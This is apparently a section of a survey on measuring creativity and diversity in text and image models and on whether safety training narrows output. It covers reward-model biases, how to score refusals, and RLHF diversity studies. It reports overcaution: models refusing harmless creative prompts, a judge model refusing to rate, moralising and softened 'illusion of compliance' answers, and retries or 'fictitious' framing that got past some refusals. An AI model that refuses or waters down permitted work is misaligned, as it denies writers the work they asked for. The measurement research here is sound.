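A cosine of 0.30 gives a score of 0.75. *CLIPScore* (2021) proposed the score for judging captions and found that it agreed with human judgments better than earlier measures did, but was weaker on news captions that require background knowledge. A single number also can't show which part of a prompt is missing. If the prompt asks for a keeper pouring poison into a red cup, a picture that leaves out only the poison may score nearly as well as a complete one.

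Question-based checks give more detail. *TIFA* (2023) pairs about 4,000 prompts with 25,000 questions, which a second model answers by looking at the pictures. For the poisoning prompt, the questions might be "Is there a keeper?", "Is there a cup?", "Is the cup red?" and "Is the keeper pouring something into the cup?" A picture that passes three of the four scores 0.75, and the tester can see which one it failed. This helps testers find softened images, and researchers have also applied TIFA to safety-tuned models. The method's main weakness is that the second model may misread an abstract or very dark picture.

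CLIPScore and TIFA both measure whether a picture follows instructions. Ten copies of the most obvious picture would do well on either.

### Detecting copies of training images

A model that only reproduced its training photographs would get an excellent FID and high precision. To check for copying, a tester embeds the training images, finds the closest match to each generated picture and inspects the closest pairs by eye. The embedding needs to match a picture even after someone has cropped, mirrored or recoloured it. One that mainly recognises subjects is unsuitable because it will match any two lighthouses.

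The tester also needs a baseline, because any picture of a lighthouse will resemble some photograph in a collection of billions. Real photographs from outside the training set can provide one. Suppose 1% of these photographs have a similarity above 0.6 to some training image, compared with 4% of the generated pictures. The higher rate suggests copying, which the tester can check by looking at the matched pairs.

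When comparing two versions of a model, the tester should search the same collection of images for both. If a developer filtered violent pictures out of one version's training data, searching only the filtered data for that version would leave fewer possible matches and make it look more original.

This kind of search has the same limits as n-gram novelty. A new scene in Edvard Munch's style would pass as original, and so would random noise. Outsiders can also usually search only public images.

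### Human ratings of originality

HEIM, a benchmark that Tony Lee and colleagues published in 2023, used human ratings to score originality, one of its twelve aspects of image generation. No model led on every aspect. The models it tested are now far out of date, but researchers still ask people about originality separately in newer studies.

The wording of the question affects what human ratings measure. In *Cultural Alien Sampler* (2025), 50 people chose the more original of two images, with instructions to consider both whether they had ever seen or imagined such a painting and whether it was interesting or valuable. A strange but dull image could lose under these instructions, so the rating mixes originality with creative quality.

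*Stable diffusion models reveal a persisting human and AI gap* (2025) combined ratings of originality, vividness, aesthetics, liking and interest into one creativity score. Visual artists' images scored highest. Non-artists' images and AI images made with human inspiration scored close together in the middle, and AI images made with less human guidance scored lowest. Readers can't tell from a combined score whether a drop comes from originality or from how much people liked the picture.

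In *DesignTaste*, a recent successor to HEIM, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) compared six image models with professionals. They turned award-winning works into 403 written briefs that did not specify the appearance, and gave the briefs to the models. On the poster briefs, the award-winning works averaged 7.7 out of 10 for originality and the models 6.2 to 7.1, but all six models scored higher than the award-winning works on visual organisation. Every model also scored lower than the award-winning works for originality on the other briefs.

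All these scores came from one model judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, with no human raters. *How LLMs See Creativity* (2026) found that model judges tended to rate images higher than people did when their reasoning focused on quality, and lower when it focused on originality. The gap in *DesignTaste* might therefore be larger or smaller with human raters. ArtArk's model ranked first, and the benchmark's code is hosted under ArtArk's name, so an independent replication would be valuable.

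The researchers also dropped 30 of the 333 non-poster tasks because at least one model's content moderation blocked them. This made the comparison between models fair, but it removed the tasks on which safety measures had an obvious effect.

### Reward models and unconventional images

Many studies score image quality with reward models, which developers also use to train image generators. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) argue in their ICML paper, *Position: Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, that these models impose an average taste even on users who ask for something else.

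One study used a language model to rewrite 300 ordinary image captions so that each included two to four qualities people usually consider faults, such as clashing colours, poor lighting or a bleak mood. Each of ten image models then generated one picture from the original caption and one from the rewritten prompt. A language model labelled which picture better matched the rewritten prompt, and its labels agreed well with human ratings. The study then gave each reward model the rewritten prompt and both pictures, and checked whether it scored the better match higher.

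A second test used pictures of happy people edited to look angry, afraid or sad, with prompts that asked for the negative emotion. The table shows how often each model preferred the matching picture. BLIP only judges whether a picture fits a text and is not a reward model.

| Model | Unconventional prompts | Anger | Fear | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | 38% | 19% | 32% | 44% |
| ImageReward | 76% | 55% | 49% | 77% |
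| BLIP | 97% | 96% | 79% | 95% |

BLIP could identify the picture that matched, so the prompts were not too hard to understand. HPSv3 did worse than chance because it tended to score the conventional or cheerful picture higher. But reward models differ widely, and PickScore chose the better match on 85% of the unconventional prompts, about as often as GPT-5 did. The results are therefore much stronger evidence against HPSv3 than against reward models in general.

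Munch's *The Scream*, the best-known example in the paper, scored 5.23 on HPSv3, while polished AI images typically score 10 to 15. About 10,000 other paintings also scored low, averaging 5.86, which would place them tenth among the twelve entries on HPSv3's own leaderboard. A tester who used HPSv3 to measure artistic quality would conclude that most modern image generators are better than the painters.

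The bias also appeared in images generated by DanceFlux, a version of FLUX tuned partly for general aesthetic appeal. In about 64% of cases, the image it made from an unconventional prompt matched that prompt no better than the image it made from the ordinary caption. It drew happy faces well when asked, but drew angry, fearful and sad ones less well than the version it was built from. Flux Krea, another version tuned to one team's taste instead of a general standard, followed unconventional prompts best in the FLUX family. This suggests that tuning for taste does not always narrow what a model can draw.

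The paper is about taste rather than safety, and it excludes unsafe content from its definition of unconventional images, so it can't show that safety training makes images blander. But it gives testers a reason to check, because a reward model could score an image lower for a frightened face or a dark room even if no safety policy forbids it. Guo and colleagues add that some earlier safety research labelled images as violence or self-harm merely because they showed negative emotions. If developers used such labels for filtering, they would remove sad pictures along with harmful ones.

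A general preference is a reasonable default. Someone who types "a lighthouse at night" probably wants an attractive, sharp picture, and the model has to use some style when the user hasn't named one. Guo and colleagues accept this and object only when the default overrides an explicit request. They found that Google's Nano Banana could produce both conventional and deliberately ugly images well, so a pleasing default need not prevent a model from following unusual instructions.

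### Attractive faces

Reward models can also favour a picture because of who is in it. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces, all presented as AI-generated, though half were real photographs. Even between two real photographs, people tended to give the higher rank to the face they found more attractive. Asking them to rank by image quality instead of their own aesthetic preference reduced the effect but did not remove it.

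Five reward models were then tested by editing one facial attribute at a time, such as age, hair colour or attractiveness, in 100 base images. Of the 40 attributes, attractiveness correlated most strongly with the score for four of the five models (0.49 to 0.68). The correlation for ImageReward was only 0.30, possibly because its training data came from raters whose instructions put less emphasis on personal taste. Edits can introduce other changes, but HPSv3's scores also correlated with attractiveness in real photographs (0.35).

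This bias can override a prompt. Mannering and colleagues asked the image model PixArt-α for "a photo of an unattractive face" and used a separate program to rate the faces' attractiveness from 0 to 1. The average attractiveness was 0.15, but it rose to 0.87 with the same prompt when they adjusted the generation process to get higher scores from the reward model HPSv2.1.

A safety measure that changed the faces in a model's pictures could therefore change the model's quality scores without making the pictures better or worse. A tester can limit this effect by including plenty of prompts without people. Mannering and colleagues also subtracted the estimated effect of attractiveness from the scores. For HPSv3 and one image model, this cut the correlation from 0.33 to 0.09.

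### Designs that meet the brief but look alike

In *Design Creativity Bench*, Rusia, Bhole and colleagues (2026) measured usefulness and variety separately. They gave 15 language models 160 briefs for pages such as dashboards and account settings. The models wrote the designs as web code, so the results do not directly apply to image generators. However, they compared the finished pages visually, with a similarity score that ignores changes in text and icons and small changes in spacing, but responds to changes in layout and colour scheme.

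Every model met more than 90% of the requirements in its briefs, and the best met 99.2%, compared with 98.0% for human designers. But different models' designs for the same brief were on average only 0.59 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, while human designs were 0.76 away from the models' designs. Rusia and colleagues call this distance originality, although it measures how much a design differs from other models' designs, not how new it looks to a rater.

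Researchers at Kombai gave each model pairs of briefs with the same purpose but different subject matter, such as two dashboards for different industries. A model's two designs had an average distance of 0.58, compared with 0.90 for the human designs. The human work came from a group of designers, and one designer working alone might have varied less. Kombai's own design gallery was among the sources the human designers could consult.

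The two distances gave very different rankings. GPT-6 Astra's designs differed most from those of other models, but it came last on the paired briefs because it kept reusing the same layout. A tester who compared a safety-trained model only with its competitors could miss this kind of repetition.

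## Counting refusals and softened answers

When a model refuses, there is no story or picture to score for creativity, so the tester has to decide how to count the refusal, and that decision can reverse the result of a study.

### One dataset, three verdicts

Suppose a model writes one story for each of 100 prompts, and raters give the stories an average of 3.5 out of 5. The developer then adds a safety measure. Given the same prompts, the model now refuses 20 and writes 80 stories, which average 3.6. These figures and the 3.7 in the last row of the table are invented.

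| How the tester treats the refusals | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves them out | 3.50 | 3.60 | +0.10 |
| Scores each one 1 out of 5 | 3.50 | 3.08 | −0.42 |
| Compares only the 80 prompts that got a story both times | 3.70 | 3.60 | −0.10 |

Leaving out the refusals produces an apparent gain because the two averages cover different prompts. The 20 prompts that the model now refuses used to produce weak stories, averaging 2.7. Excluding them raises the average even though the stories for the remaining prompts got worse.

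Scoring each refusal as 1 includes the lost stories in the overall score, but the tester chose that value, and choosing 0 instead would lower it from 3.08 to 2.88. The overall score also combines the effects of refusals, which account for 0.34 of the 0.42 drop, and poorer stories, which account for the other 0.08.

The paired comparison isolates the change in the writing but ignores stories lost to refusals, so a model that refused 99 prompts and wrote one excellent story would score very well. Testers should therefore report the refusal rate (20%), the paired change (−0.10) and the overall change (−0.42) together. They should also state the value they gave a refusal, so that readers who prefer another value can recalculate the overall change.

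If the safety measure is a filter run on the original 100 stories, the paired change is zero because the filter doesn't alter the stories that pass. If the 80 stories that pass average 3.6 and the 20 blocked ones average 3.1, the mean rises from 3.5 to 3.6 only because the filter removed the other 20.

Pairing is harder when the tester takes several samples per prompt, because a model may refuse a request once and grant it the next time. In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026) had five open models translate and summarise passages from Swiss criminal rulings, three times per prompt. They attributed about 27% of the variation in the models' behaviour to chance. If a prompt yields six stories and four refusals, the six stories may be milder than the four refused ones would have been, so pairing by prompt doesn't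 remove all the bias. The tester can check for this by separately examining the prompts that the model never refused.

### What disappears with the refusals

Refusals usually cluster on certain prompts. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, studied this clustering in tests for social bias, where researchers often delete refusals before scoring. They collected 720 responses from three small models to prompts about Americans and North Koreans. Llama 3.1 produced all 154 confirmed refusals. In one half of the data, it refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans, and deleting the refusals hid this difference.

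Scoring the refusals as ordinary text gave misleading results. One word list flagged almost nothing in them as offensive, so the group that Llama refused more often looked less biased. Another list flagged every refusal, but only because the list included "can" and the program had split "can't" in two. Creativity metrics could also give refusals misleading scores, since a polite refusal is fluent and grammatical.

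Keyword searches can miss refusals. Kashif and colleagues' search initially missed 20 because "can't" appeared with a curly apostrophe in the model's output. In the other half of the data, the same error made Llama's refusal rate for North Korean prompts look 1.15 times the rate for American prompts, when it was 1.76 times. They recommend reporting each group's refusal rate beside the scores of its completed answers. In a creativity study, the groups would be harmless prompts, dark but permitted prompts, and disallowed prompts.

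A tester can also check how much the treatment of refusals affects the result. *GYROval* (2026), a test of language models' cultural values, excludes refusals but reports how many there were, then repeats the analysis with each refusal replaced by the most common answer to that question. In the story example, the tester could give each refused prompt its old score. The overall change would then be −0.08, compared with −0.42 when refusals count as 1, so the tester would conclude that the model got worse either way.

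### How refusals distort diversity

Refusals can raise or lower a diversity score. In the invented example below, a model writes ten fairly similar stories for one prompt. After safety training, it writes six such stories and refuses four times. Lower self-BLEU and higher embedding distance both indicate more diversity.

| Set of ten responses | Self-BLEU | Mean embedding distance |
|---|---|---|
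| Ten stories | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Six stories and four identical refusals | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Six stories and four reworded refusals | 0.22 | 0.48 |

The example assumes that each story keeps a self-BLEU of 0.30. An identical refusal scores 1 because it matches the other refusals perfectly, which makes the set look less diverse. A reworded refusal scores 0.10, which makes the set look more diverse. Measured by embedding distance, both kinds of refusal nearly double the apparent diversity, because a refusal is so unlike a story. The scores would show no diversity only if the model refused all ten times in the same words.

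The wording of refusals has changed over time. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models. GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3.1 refused in the older style, mostly without giving a reason and often from a template. Most of the others usually gave ethical reasons, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in 92% of its refusals. At the same refusal rate, refusals might therefore lower an older model's measured word-level diversity and raise a newer one's. Removing refusals before measuring diversity and comparing equal numbers of stories avoids this problem.

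### Intended refusals and false refusals

A refusal rate alone can't show whether a model is too cautious. Suppose a policy disallows 20 of 100 prompts, and two models each refuse 20 prompts. Model A refuses 18 of the disallowed prompts and 2 of the 80 allowed ones, a false refusal rate of 2.5%. Model B refuses 8 disallowed prompts and 12 allowed ones, a false refusal rate of 15%. B is worse for writers and answers 12 requests that it should have refused. Disallowed prompts shouldn't count towards the overall creativity score, because a low mark for an intended refusal would penalise a model for following the policy.

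Some refusals of creative prompts are hard to defend under any policy. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (Koenitz, Barbara and Eladhari, 2026) tested models on 20 kinds of task for designers of interactive stories, such as dialogue, puzzles and maps. GPT Image 2 refused to draw a map for an escape from a mental hospital. Claude Fable 5 refused four harmless prompts over several attempts, two of them for puzzles, and labelled them "violative cyber content". A safety measure aimed at hacking can therefore block fiction unrelated to hacking.

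The benchmark's judge, Claude Sonnet 5, also refused to give two ratings for a puzzle by Gemini 3.5 Flash. Koenitz and colleagues kept the ratings from the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead. Refusal is therefore another failing of model judges, and a tester who switches judges when one refuses no longer measures every output by the same standard.

The researchers also got around some refusals by trying again, and others by stating in the prompt that the content was fictitious. Some reasoning models misunderstood the task rather than refusing for safety reasons. Asked about a character's childhood fear of bananas, one replied that it had no specific game in mind and didn't want to invent details. The researchers fixed this by telling the model to act as a narrative designer. They documented the changes, but the scores are harder to compare when some models needed extra attempts or different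 wording.

The published averages suggest that the treatment of refusals can change a ranking. Fable 5 refused two of the four puzzle prompts, yet its puzzle average was 3.42 out of 5. If the refusals had counted as zero, the other two answers would have needed an impossible average of 6.84, so the benchmark must have left the refusals out or obtained answers later. Fable 5's overall average was 3.91, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 3.87. Counting all four of Fable 5's refusals as zero would almost certainly have reversed that order.

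A benchmark's prompts may not resemble what people ask for. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues, 2026) examined 275,635 story requests from a public collection of chatbot conversations. The models refused about 23% of explicit requests (those with sexual, fetish or body-humour content) and 1.9% of the others. If stories average 3.5 and a refusal scores 1, a refusal rate of 1.9% lowers the average by about 0.05 points, while a rate of 23% lowers it by nearly 0.6.

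Neither figure is a false refusal rate, because many of the explicit requests may have broken the developer's rules, and some of the other requests may have been violent or otherwise disallowed. The models were old, from GPT-3.5 to o1-mini, so current rates could be quite different.

### Warnings in place of refusals

A model can refuse rarely and still treat sensitive material differently. In *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books*, Yu, Knox and Wang (2026) asked six models 17 questions about each of 400 books. People had formally asked American schools or libraries to restrict half of the books. The models refused only 30 times in 40,800 answers, or 0.07%. For the books people had asked to restrict, the rate was 0.13%.

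Warnings such as "mature content" were much more common, appearing in 44.6% of answers about restricted books and 33.3% of answers about the others. Hedging phrases such as "consider whether" were 3.2 percentage points more common for restricted books. The researchers found these phrases with a keyword search, which agreed well with manual checks (kappa = 0.88).

Part of the gap in warnings may come from models describing the books accurately. The gap was widest, at 19 points, for a question about why people had challenged the book, and a good answer has to mention the content they objected to. The models were also answering questions about existing books, not writing fiction. The study is still a good reason to record warnings separately, since counting only refusals would have shown almost no difference between the two groups of books.

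### A rubric for softened answers

Keyword searches can find refusals and warnings but often miss softened answers, which may contain no telltale phrase. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how users see different kinds of refusal, describes answers that give only general information and create "an illusion of compliance". Li, Wang and colleagues therefore code responses by the content they deliver, regardless of any stated refusal or compliance. The table applies this principle to the prompt in which a lighthouse keeper narrates how he poisons his replacement.

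| Response | Code |
|---|---|
| The story as requested | Complete |
| The story as requested, then advice on where to seek help | Complete, with a warning |
| A sentence declining the request, then the full story | Complete, with refusal wording |
| A story in which the replacement recovers and the keeper apologises | Softened |
| A story about the keeper's retirement, with no explanation | Substituted |
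| An explanation of why the model won't write the story | Refused |
| An error message from a safety filter | Blocked |

Researchers disagree about some of these cases. *ALTSTEER* (2026), which presents a method for steering models from flat refusals towards constructive alternatives, would classify the third response as a partial refusal. Testers can use either rule as long as they apply it to both versions of the model. They also need a code for technical failures. In GenAI4IDN, Sonnet 5 sometimes used up its whole output allowance on reasoning and returned nothing, which a careless tester could mistake for a block.

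The "softened" category covers everything from a missing detail to a different ending, so it needs a scale. The tester can list the elements the prompt asked for, such as a poisoning, a death and a guilty narrator. Coders then give each element 2 points if it appears as requested, 1 if the model toned it down and 0 if it is missing. They shouldn't know which version of the model wrote each story, and they should also score a few harmless details from the prompt, such as a broken lamp. If the safety-trained version loses points only on the dark elements, it is probably softening them. If it also loses points on the harmless details, it may be worse at following instructions.

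In rewriting tasks, a tester can compare the output directly with the original text. *What's Taboo for You?* (2025) has experts judge how sensitive a text is before and after a model paraphrases it. A tester could ask both versions of a model to rewrite the same human-written violent scene and compare how much of the violence each one removes.

### How reliably people and models can code softening

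In Li, Wang and colleagues' study, two people agreed perfectly on whether 100 responses complied fully, partly or not at all, and GPT-5.5 matched their final labels 95% of the time. But the requests were harmful, 77 of the 100 responses were clear non-compliance, and only 4% of responses in the full study were partial compliance, so the high agreement is weak evidence that softened fiction can be labelled reliably. GPT-5.5 also refused to label 0.5% of the responses.

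In the court study, three model judges agreed almost perfectly on refusals (a kappa of 0.98) and fairly well on disclaimers (0.75 to 0.80), but they couldn't score sanitised wording consistently, so Wuhrmann and colleagues dropped that measure. The judges were assessing translations and summaries, which should stay faithful to a source text. Softening is probably even harder to code in an original story, which has no source to check against. Counting disclaimers was still useful, because Gemma 4 refused almost nothing but added a disclaimer to 26.5% of its translations.

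In Li, Qu and Chang's *Lighting Up or Dimming Down?* (2026), the researchers themselves coded 24 creative-writing sessions with one Gemini model. By majority vote, they judged that the model toned down emotion in 20.8% of sessions and moralised in 25%. They agreed better on toned-down emotion (kappa 0.63) than on moralising (0.45), and they recommend graded scales over yes/no labels. The model moralised in five of the 12 sessions on harmless subjects, such as making breakfast, and in one of the 12 on subjects such as a serial killer. This is weak evidence of a real difference, but it is a good reason to code harmless stories for softening too.

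### What a refusal costs a writer

Scoring every refusal as 1 treats refusals as equally bad for everyone. *Beyond Compliance* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested how 22 creative writers reacted to refusals. Each writer brought three requests from their own work, for planning, drafting and reviewing. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to refuse these harmless requests in several tones, give reasons and suggest activities that didn't involve AI. The writers knew beforehand that it would refuse.

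The writers' acceptance of refusals varied in degree. Qin and colleagues use "acceptance" to mean a willingness to reflect on the use of AI instead of ignoring the refusal or switching to another system. One writer didn't want refusals at the start of a project, when ideas were unclear and it was easier to give up. Another found them annoying once the ideas were clear and only needed writing down. A third welcomed them at any stage as a way to develop as a writer. Writers who saw AI as a tool disliked being scolded, while some others found harsh criticism motivating.

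The writers generally wanted both reasons and alternatives. But the refusals in the study weren't safety refusals, and a crime novelist may be less receptive to a suggestion to visit a café for inspiration when a model has just declined to write a murder scene. The study also didn't measure whether refusals improved anyone's finished work. To learn how much safety refusals hinder writers, a tester could show them real refusals of their own dark scenes and ask whether they would revise the request, write the scene themselves or use a different model.

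## Testing whether safety training makes texts more alike

Many papers report that "alignment" makes a language model's writing less varied. The word usually covers preference tuning for helpfulness, style and safety together, and sometimes supervised fine-tuning as well. What we can learn about safety training from such a paper depends on which training step the researchers varied and whether that step's data included safety examples.

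### Summaries judged only for quality

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, ran one of the first careful tests. They trained LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta, to summarise Reddit posts, first with SFT and then with RLHF. Their reward model learned from about 64,000 human choices between two summaries. They then had each version write 16 summaries for each of 500 posts.

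The RLHF model's summaries of the same post were much more alike than the SFT model's, both in their word sequences and in their embeddings, but an entailment-based score showed no meaningful difference. The RLHF model's summaries of different posts were also slightly more alike, which suggests that it had drifted towards one style whatever the post was about. The same trends appeared in several sizes of OPT, another open model.

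The people who compared the summaries judged quality and had no instructions about harm, so RLHF can make texts more alike without any safety data.

Kirk and colleagues also tried best-of-N sampling, in which the SFT model writes 16 summaries and the reward model picks one. This uses the same reward model but doesn't change the language model's weights. Across different posts, the chosen summaries were about as varied as the SFT model's, or more so, in words and embeddings. The narrowing across posts must therefore come partly from how reinforcement learning changes the model, and not just from which summaries the reward model scores highly.

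The result may not hold for longer writing. In initial experiments on general instructions, the researchers saw no meaningful difference in diversity. They suspect their scores work poorly on long answers, and RLHF models tend to write longer ones.

### Base models and finished models

*Creativity Has Left the Chat* (Mohammadi, 2024) compared the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B. In one experiment, each model generated 100 fictional customers and their reviews of a coffee machine that connects to a smartwatch. The base model's customers had many nationalities and covered all 16 Myers-Briggs personality types. The chat model's customers came from three countries, had six personality types and were all aged 28 to 35. Nearly all of them were women, and nearly all of their reviews were positive.

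In another experiment, each model continued the words "Grace Hopper was" 200 times. The average similarity between two continuations was 0.16 for the base model and 0.35 for the chat model. Both models received the same bare text, so the markers that usually surround a chat message can't explain the gap. The score is based on the words the texts share, with extra weight on rare ones, though Mohammadi treats it as a measure of meaning.

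The chat model's continuations also fell into four clusters. When Mohammadi changed "was" to "was not" in one continuation, the model eventually returned to one of its usual accounts of Hopper's life.

The experiments can't show that debiasing was responsible, despite the paper's subtitle, *The Price of Debiasing Language Models*. Meta had trained the chat model with both SFT and RLHF, and the RLHF reward combined helpfulness with safety. SFT or either part of the reward could have produced the clusters and the delighted customers in the model's outputs.

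Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, came closer to isolating the effect of preference tuning. They used five pairs of models, all with 7 billion parameters. In most pairs, both models had been trained to follow instructions, but only one had then had preference tuning, with feedback from people or another model.

Each model simulated 150 people, each of whom named a colour twice for each of 199 words, such as "chalk" and "obligation". The researchers measured how much the differences between people exceeded the differences between one person's two answers. Real people scored 15.8, and no model came close to that. Preference tuning lowered the score by about 0.5, which was statistically significant but small compared with the gap between models and people.

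In a second task, the simulated people said which of two animals or politicians was more similar to a third. From the answers, the researchers estimated the probability that a population held more than one concept of each word. For real people, this probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Preference tuning lowered the probability for the models by 0.08 on average. The Gemma models were an exception in both tasks, at least under some settings. Two models without preference tuning gave so many invalid answers to the colour question that only three complete pairs remained.

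Safety training might help explain one result from Murthy and colleagues, although they did not vary safety data. People disagreed more about politicians than about animals, but most of the models did not show this difference. The researchers speculate that developers target political subjects more heavily in alignment. However, the difference was also generally missing from models without preference tuning, so alignment can't be the whole reason.

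West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared the Llama 3.1 base model with four tuned versions. Three came from successive stages of Tulu 3, an open training recipe, so the results can show at which stage a change occurred. In one test, a game of hide-and-seek, the model chose a hiding place each round and a program searched the place the model was most likely to choose. The score is the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost, and a perfectly random player would get about 71.

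| Version of Llama 3.1 70B | Hide-and-seek score |
|---|---|
| Base model | 51 |
| After SFT | 6 |
| After SFT and DPO | −30 |
| After SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning | −34 |

SFT and DPO each made the model far more predictable, and the final stage added little. As with Olmo 3, nobody separated the safety examples in each stage from the rest.

The same researchers held poetry contests on four everyday topics. Each contest had five poems from the base model and five from each of two tuned models, and people compared the poems in pairs. The base model wrote the most original poem all four times, which would happen about 1% of the time if the three models were equally original. Its winning poem about coffee includes the line "Stimulate; neurotransmitters go insane". The base model never won for pleasantness and won only once when people chose the poem they preferred. Four contests is a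 very small sample, and none of the topics would raise safety concerns.

### Four methods with safety data

Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, measured diversity and safety in the same models. They started with a version of LLaMA-7B that had gone through SFT on general instructions, and they trained it further with DPO and three other methods:

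- **PPO** is the reinforcement learning algorithm that many developers use for RLHF.
- **KTO** needs only a label of good or bad for each answer.
- **ORPO** combines imitation of good answers with a penalty for bad ones.

Every method used the same training mix of about 9,700 general examples and 10,800 safety examples. Safety data made up roughly half of the mix, a far larger share than in the earlier invented examples.

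To measure diversity, the researchers had each model write 16 answers to each prompt in three sets of harmless instructions and one set of posts to summarise. To measure safety, they sent the models harmful requests and had a larger model, LLaMA-3.1-70B, judge the answers. People agreed with it 98.4% of the time on whether a model had wrongly complied.

The table gives results at temperature 1.0. The diversity scores are averages over the four harmless sets, and the last column covers 1,000 harmful requests from the DataAdvisor dataset.

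| Training | Embedding distance | Length-corrected distinct n-grams | Unsafe answers to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.282 | 0.770 | 91% |
| SFT, then PPO | 0.279 | 0.770 | 2% |
| SFT, then DPO | 0.264 | 0.781 | 2% |
| SFT, then KTO | 0.240 | 0.784 | 34% |
| SFT, then ORPO | 0.289 | 0.800 | 46% |

Janiak and colleagues conclude that every method except ORPO reduced embedding diversity. The reduction is clear for DPO and KTO, whose averages fell by 6% and 15%, but not for PPO. PPO scored higher than the SFT model on two of the four sets, and its average was only 1% lower, which could easily be noise.

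The word-based score stayed level or rose slightly, so the models were using at least as wide a range of phrases to express a narrower range of meanings. The researchers' combined diversity score therefore hardly changed. Averaged over the four sets, it ranges from 0.47 to 0.48, with the SFT model at 0.47. For summaries at this temperature, the published combined score seems to be inverted, since it equals one minus the average of the embedding and n-gram scores. Reversing it gives a range of 0.51 to 0.54, with the SFT model at 0.53, so the combined score still hardly changes.

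In the table, greater safety doesn't consistently come with less variety. PPO made the model almost as safe as DPO did but reduced diversity much less. KTO reduced diversity the most, yet the model still gave unsafe answers to a third of the harmful requests. If learning to be safe made the answers alike, the safest models should have been the least varied. These results are evidence against a fixed trade-off between safety and variety, but they aren't conclusive because the methods differ in too many other ways.

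Refusals don't explain the differences either. The prompts in the diversity test were harmless, and every model refused about 5% of them or fewer.

### The model that nobody trained

Janiak and colleagues compare an SFT model that has had no preference tuning with models tuned on both safety and other preference data. Differences between them could come from the safety data or from preference tuning in general, so the setup does not support the claim that it "isolates the incremental effect of introducing safety preference data". They tested no model tuned on only one of the two kinds of data.

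The most useful model to add would be one trained on the 9,700 general examples alone. For DPO, embedding distance fell by 0.018, from 0.282 to 0.264. If the added model scored 0.266, general preference tuning would account for 0.016 of that drop and adding safety data for 0.002. If it scored 0.280, those shares would be reversed, and the results in the table are compatible with either score.

A careful study would also include a version trained on general examples in place of the 10,800 safety examples. Researchers could train both versions with fairly little compute, since the model and datasets are public and the model is small by current standards.

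With PPO, general tuning and safety data together reduced embedding distance by about 1%, so the safety data probably reduced diversity very little. Its effect could have been larger only if the general examples had increased diversity and offset the loss. This tentative inference applies to short answers from a 2023 model, measured by a score that misses much of what readers notice. It is weak evidence about whether safety data narrows the plots of a current model's stories.

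None of the five experiments described so far trained the same model with and without safety data while keeping the rest of the training fixed, so they barely measure the effect of adding safety data. Together they give good evidence that post-training as a whole makes texts more alike in meaning, and Kirk and colleagues show that this can happen without any safety data.

### Counting only the good answers

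Not everyone agrees that post-training reduces diversity in a way that matters. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula et al., 2025) counts diversity only among answers of sufficient quality. According to Karouzos and colleagues' summary, preference-tuned models score higher on diversity by this standard.

In an invented example, a base model and a preference-tuned model each write ten stories about a lighthouse keeper. A reader then throws out the ones that make no sense.

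| | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct plots among all ten stories | 10 | 6 |
| Stories that pass the quality check | 4 | 9 |
| Distinct plots among the stories that pass | 4 | 6 |
| Distinct plots per story that passes | 1.00 | 0.67 |

The base model does better in the first row because six pieces of nonsense all count as different plots. The tuned model does better in the third row because it gives a user six usable ideas instead of four. The base model does better again in the fourth row because none of its good stories repeats another.

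The third and fourth rows apply to different situations. A writer who asks for ten stories and reads them all is better off with the tuned model. A publisher who can generate 10,000 stories and filter them may do better with the base model, because it might keep producing new plots long after the tuned model has run out.

This may explain why Karouzos and colleagues found narrowing even among correct answers. They measured how much those answers differed from one another, as in the fourth row. On most tasks with checkable answers, the finished Olmo 3 models gave the equivalent of 1.3 to 1.6 different correct answers in a sample of 16. The base model gave about 1.7, although far fewer of its answers were correct. So tuned models can give more distinct good answers in total even though their good answers are more alike.

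The result also depends on the quality bar. If the reader in the example kept every grammatical story, the base model might have eight passing stories, each with a different plot, and it would lead in the third row too. Researchers who use such a score should show how the result changes with the bar. If a model judge sets the bar, they should first check the judge for bias against dark stories.

This debate matters less for safety training. Quality gates change the result of a comparison when one model writes a lot of nonsense, as base models do. A proper test of safety data would compare two finished versions of a model that both write coherent stories nearly every time, so almost all the stories would pass and the gated and ungated scores would be similar.

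### How mild preferences narrow a model

If safety data isn't the main cause, something else in post-training must be, and one candidate is raters' taste for conventional writing. In West and Potts' contests, people tended to prefer more pleasant poems (a rank correlation of 0.34), but their preferences were almost unrelated to originality (−0.08).

The mathematics of RLHF shows how a mild preference can have a large effect. The training raises a story's reward while penalising the model for moving away from its SFT version. A number β sets the strength of the penalty. If the training reached its ideal solution, the probability of a story y would be proportional to

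p(y) × e^(r(y)/β),

where p(y) is its probability under the SFT model and r(y) is its reward.

Suppose the SFT model is equally likely to write a sad story or a strange one, and the reward model scores the sad one 0.1 higher. With the β of 0.05 that Kirk and colleagues used, the sad story becomes e^(0.1/0.05), or about 7.4, times as likely as the strange one, so the model writes it 88% of the time. If the reward gap is 0.2, the model writes the sad story 98% of the time, even though the people whose preferences trained the reward model may have liked it only a little more.

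Suppose the total reward is a quality score plus a safety score. The formula suggests that the safety score should do no harm if it is the same for the sad and strange stories, because it then multiplies both probabilities by the same factor and doesn't affect the choice between them. If the strange story gets a lower safety score, perhaps because its keeper owns a knife, it becomes less likely relative to the sad one. A tester with access to a safety reward model can check for this by scoring a few hundred harmless stories and seeing whether the unusual or gloomy ones score lower.

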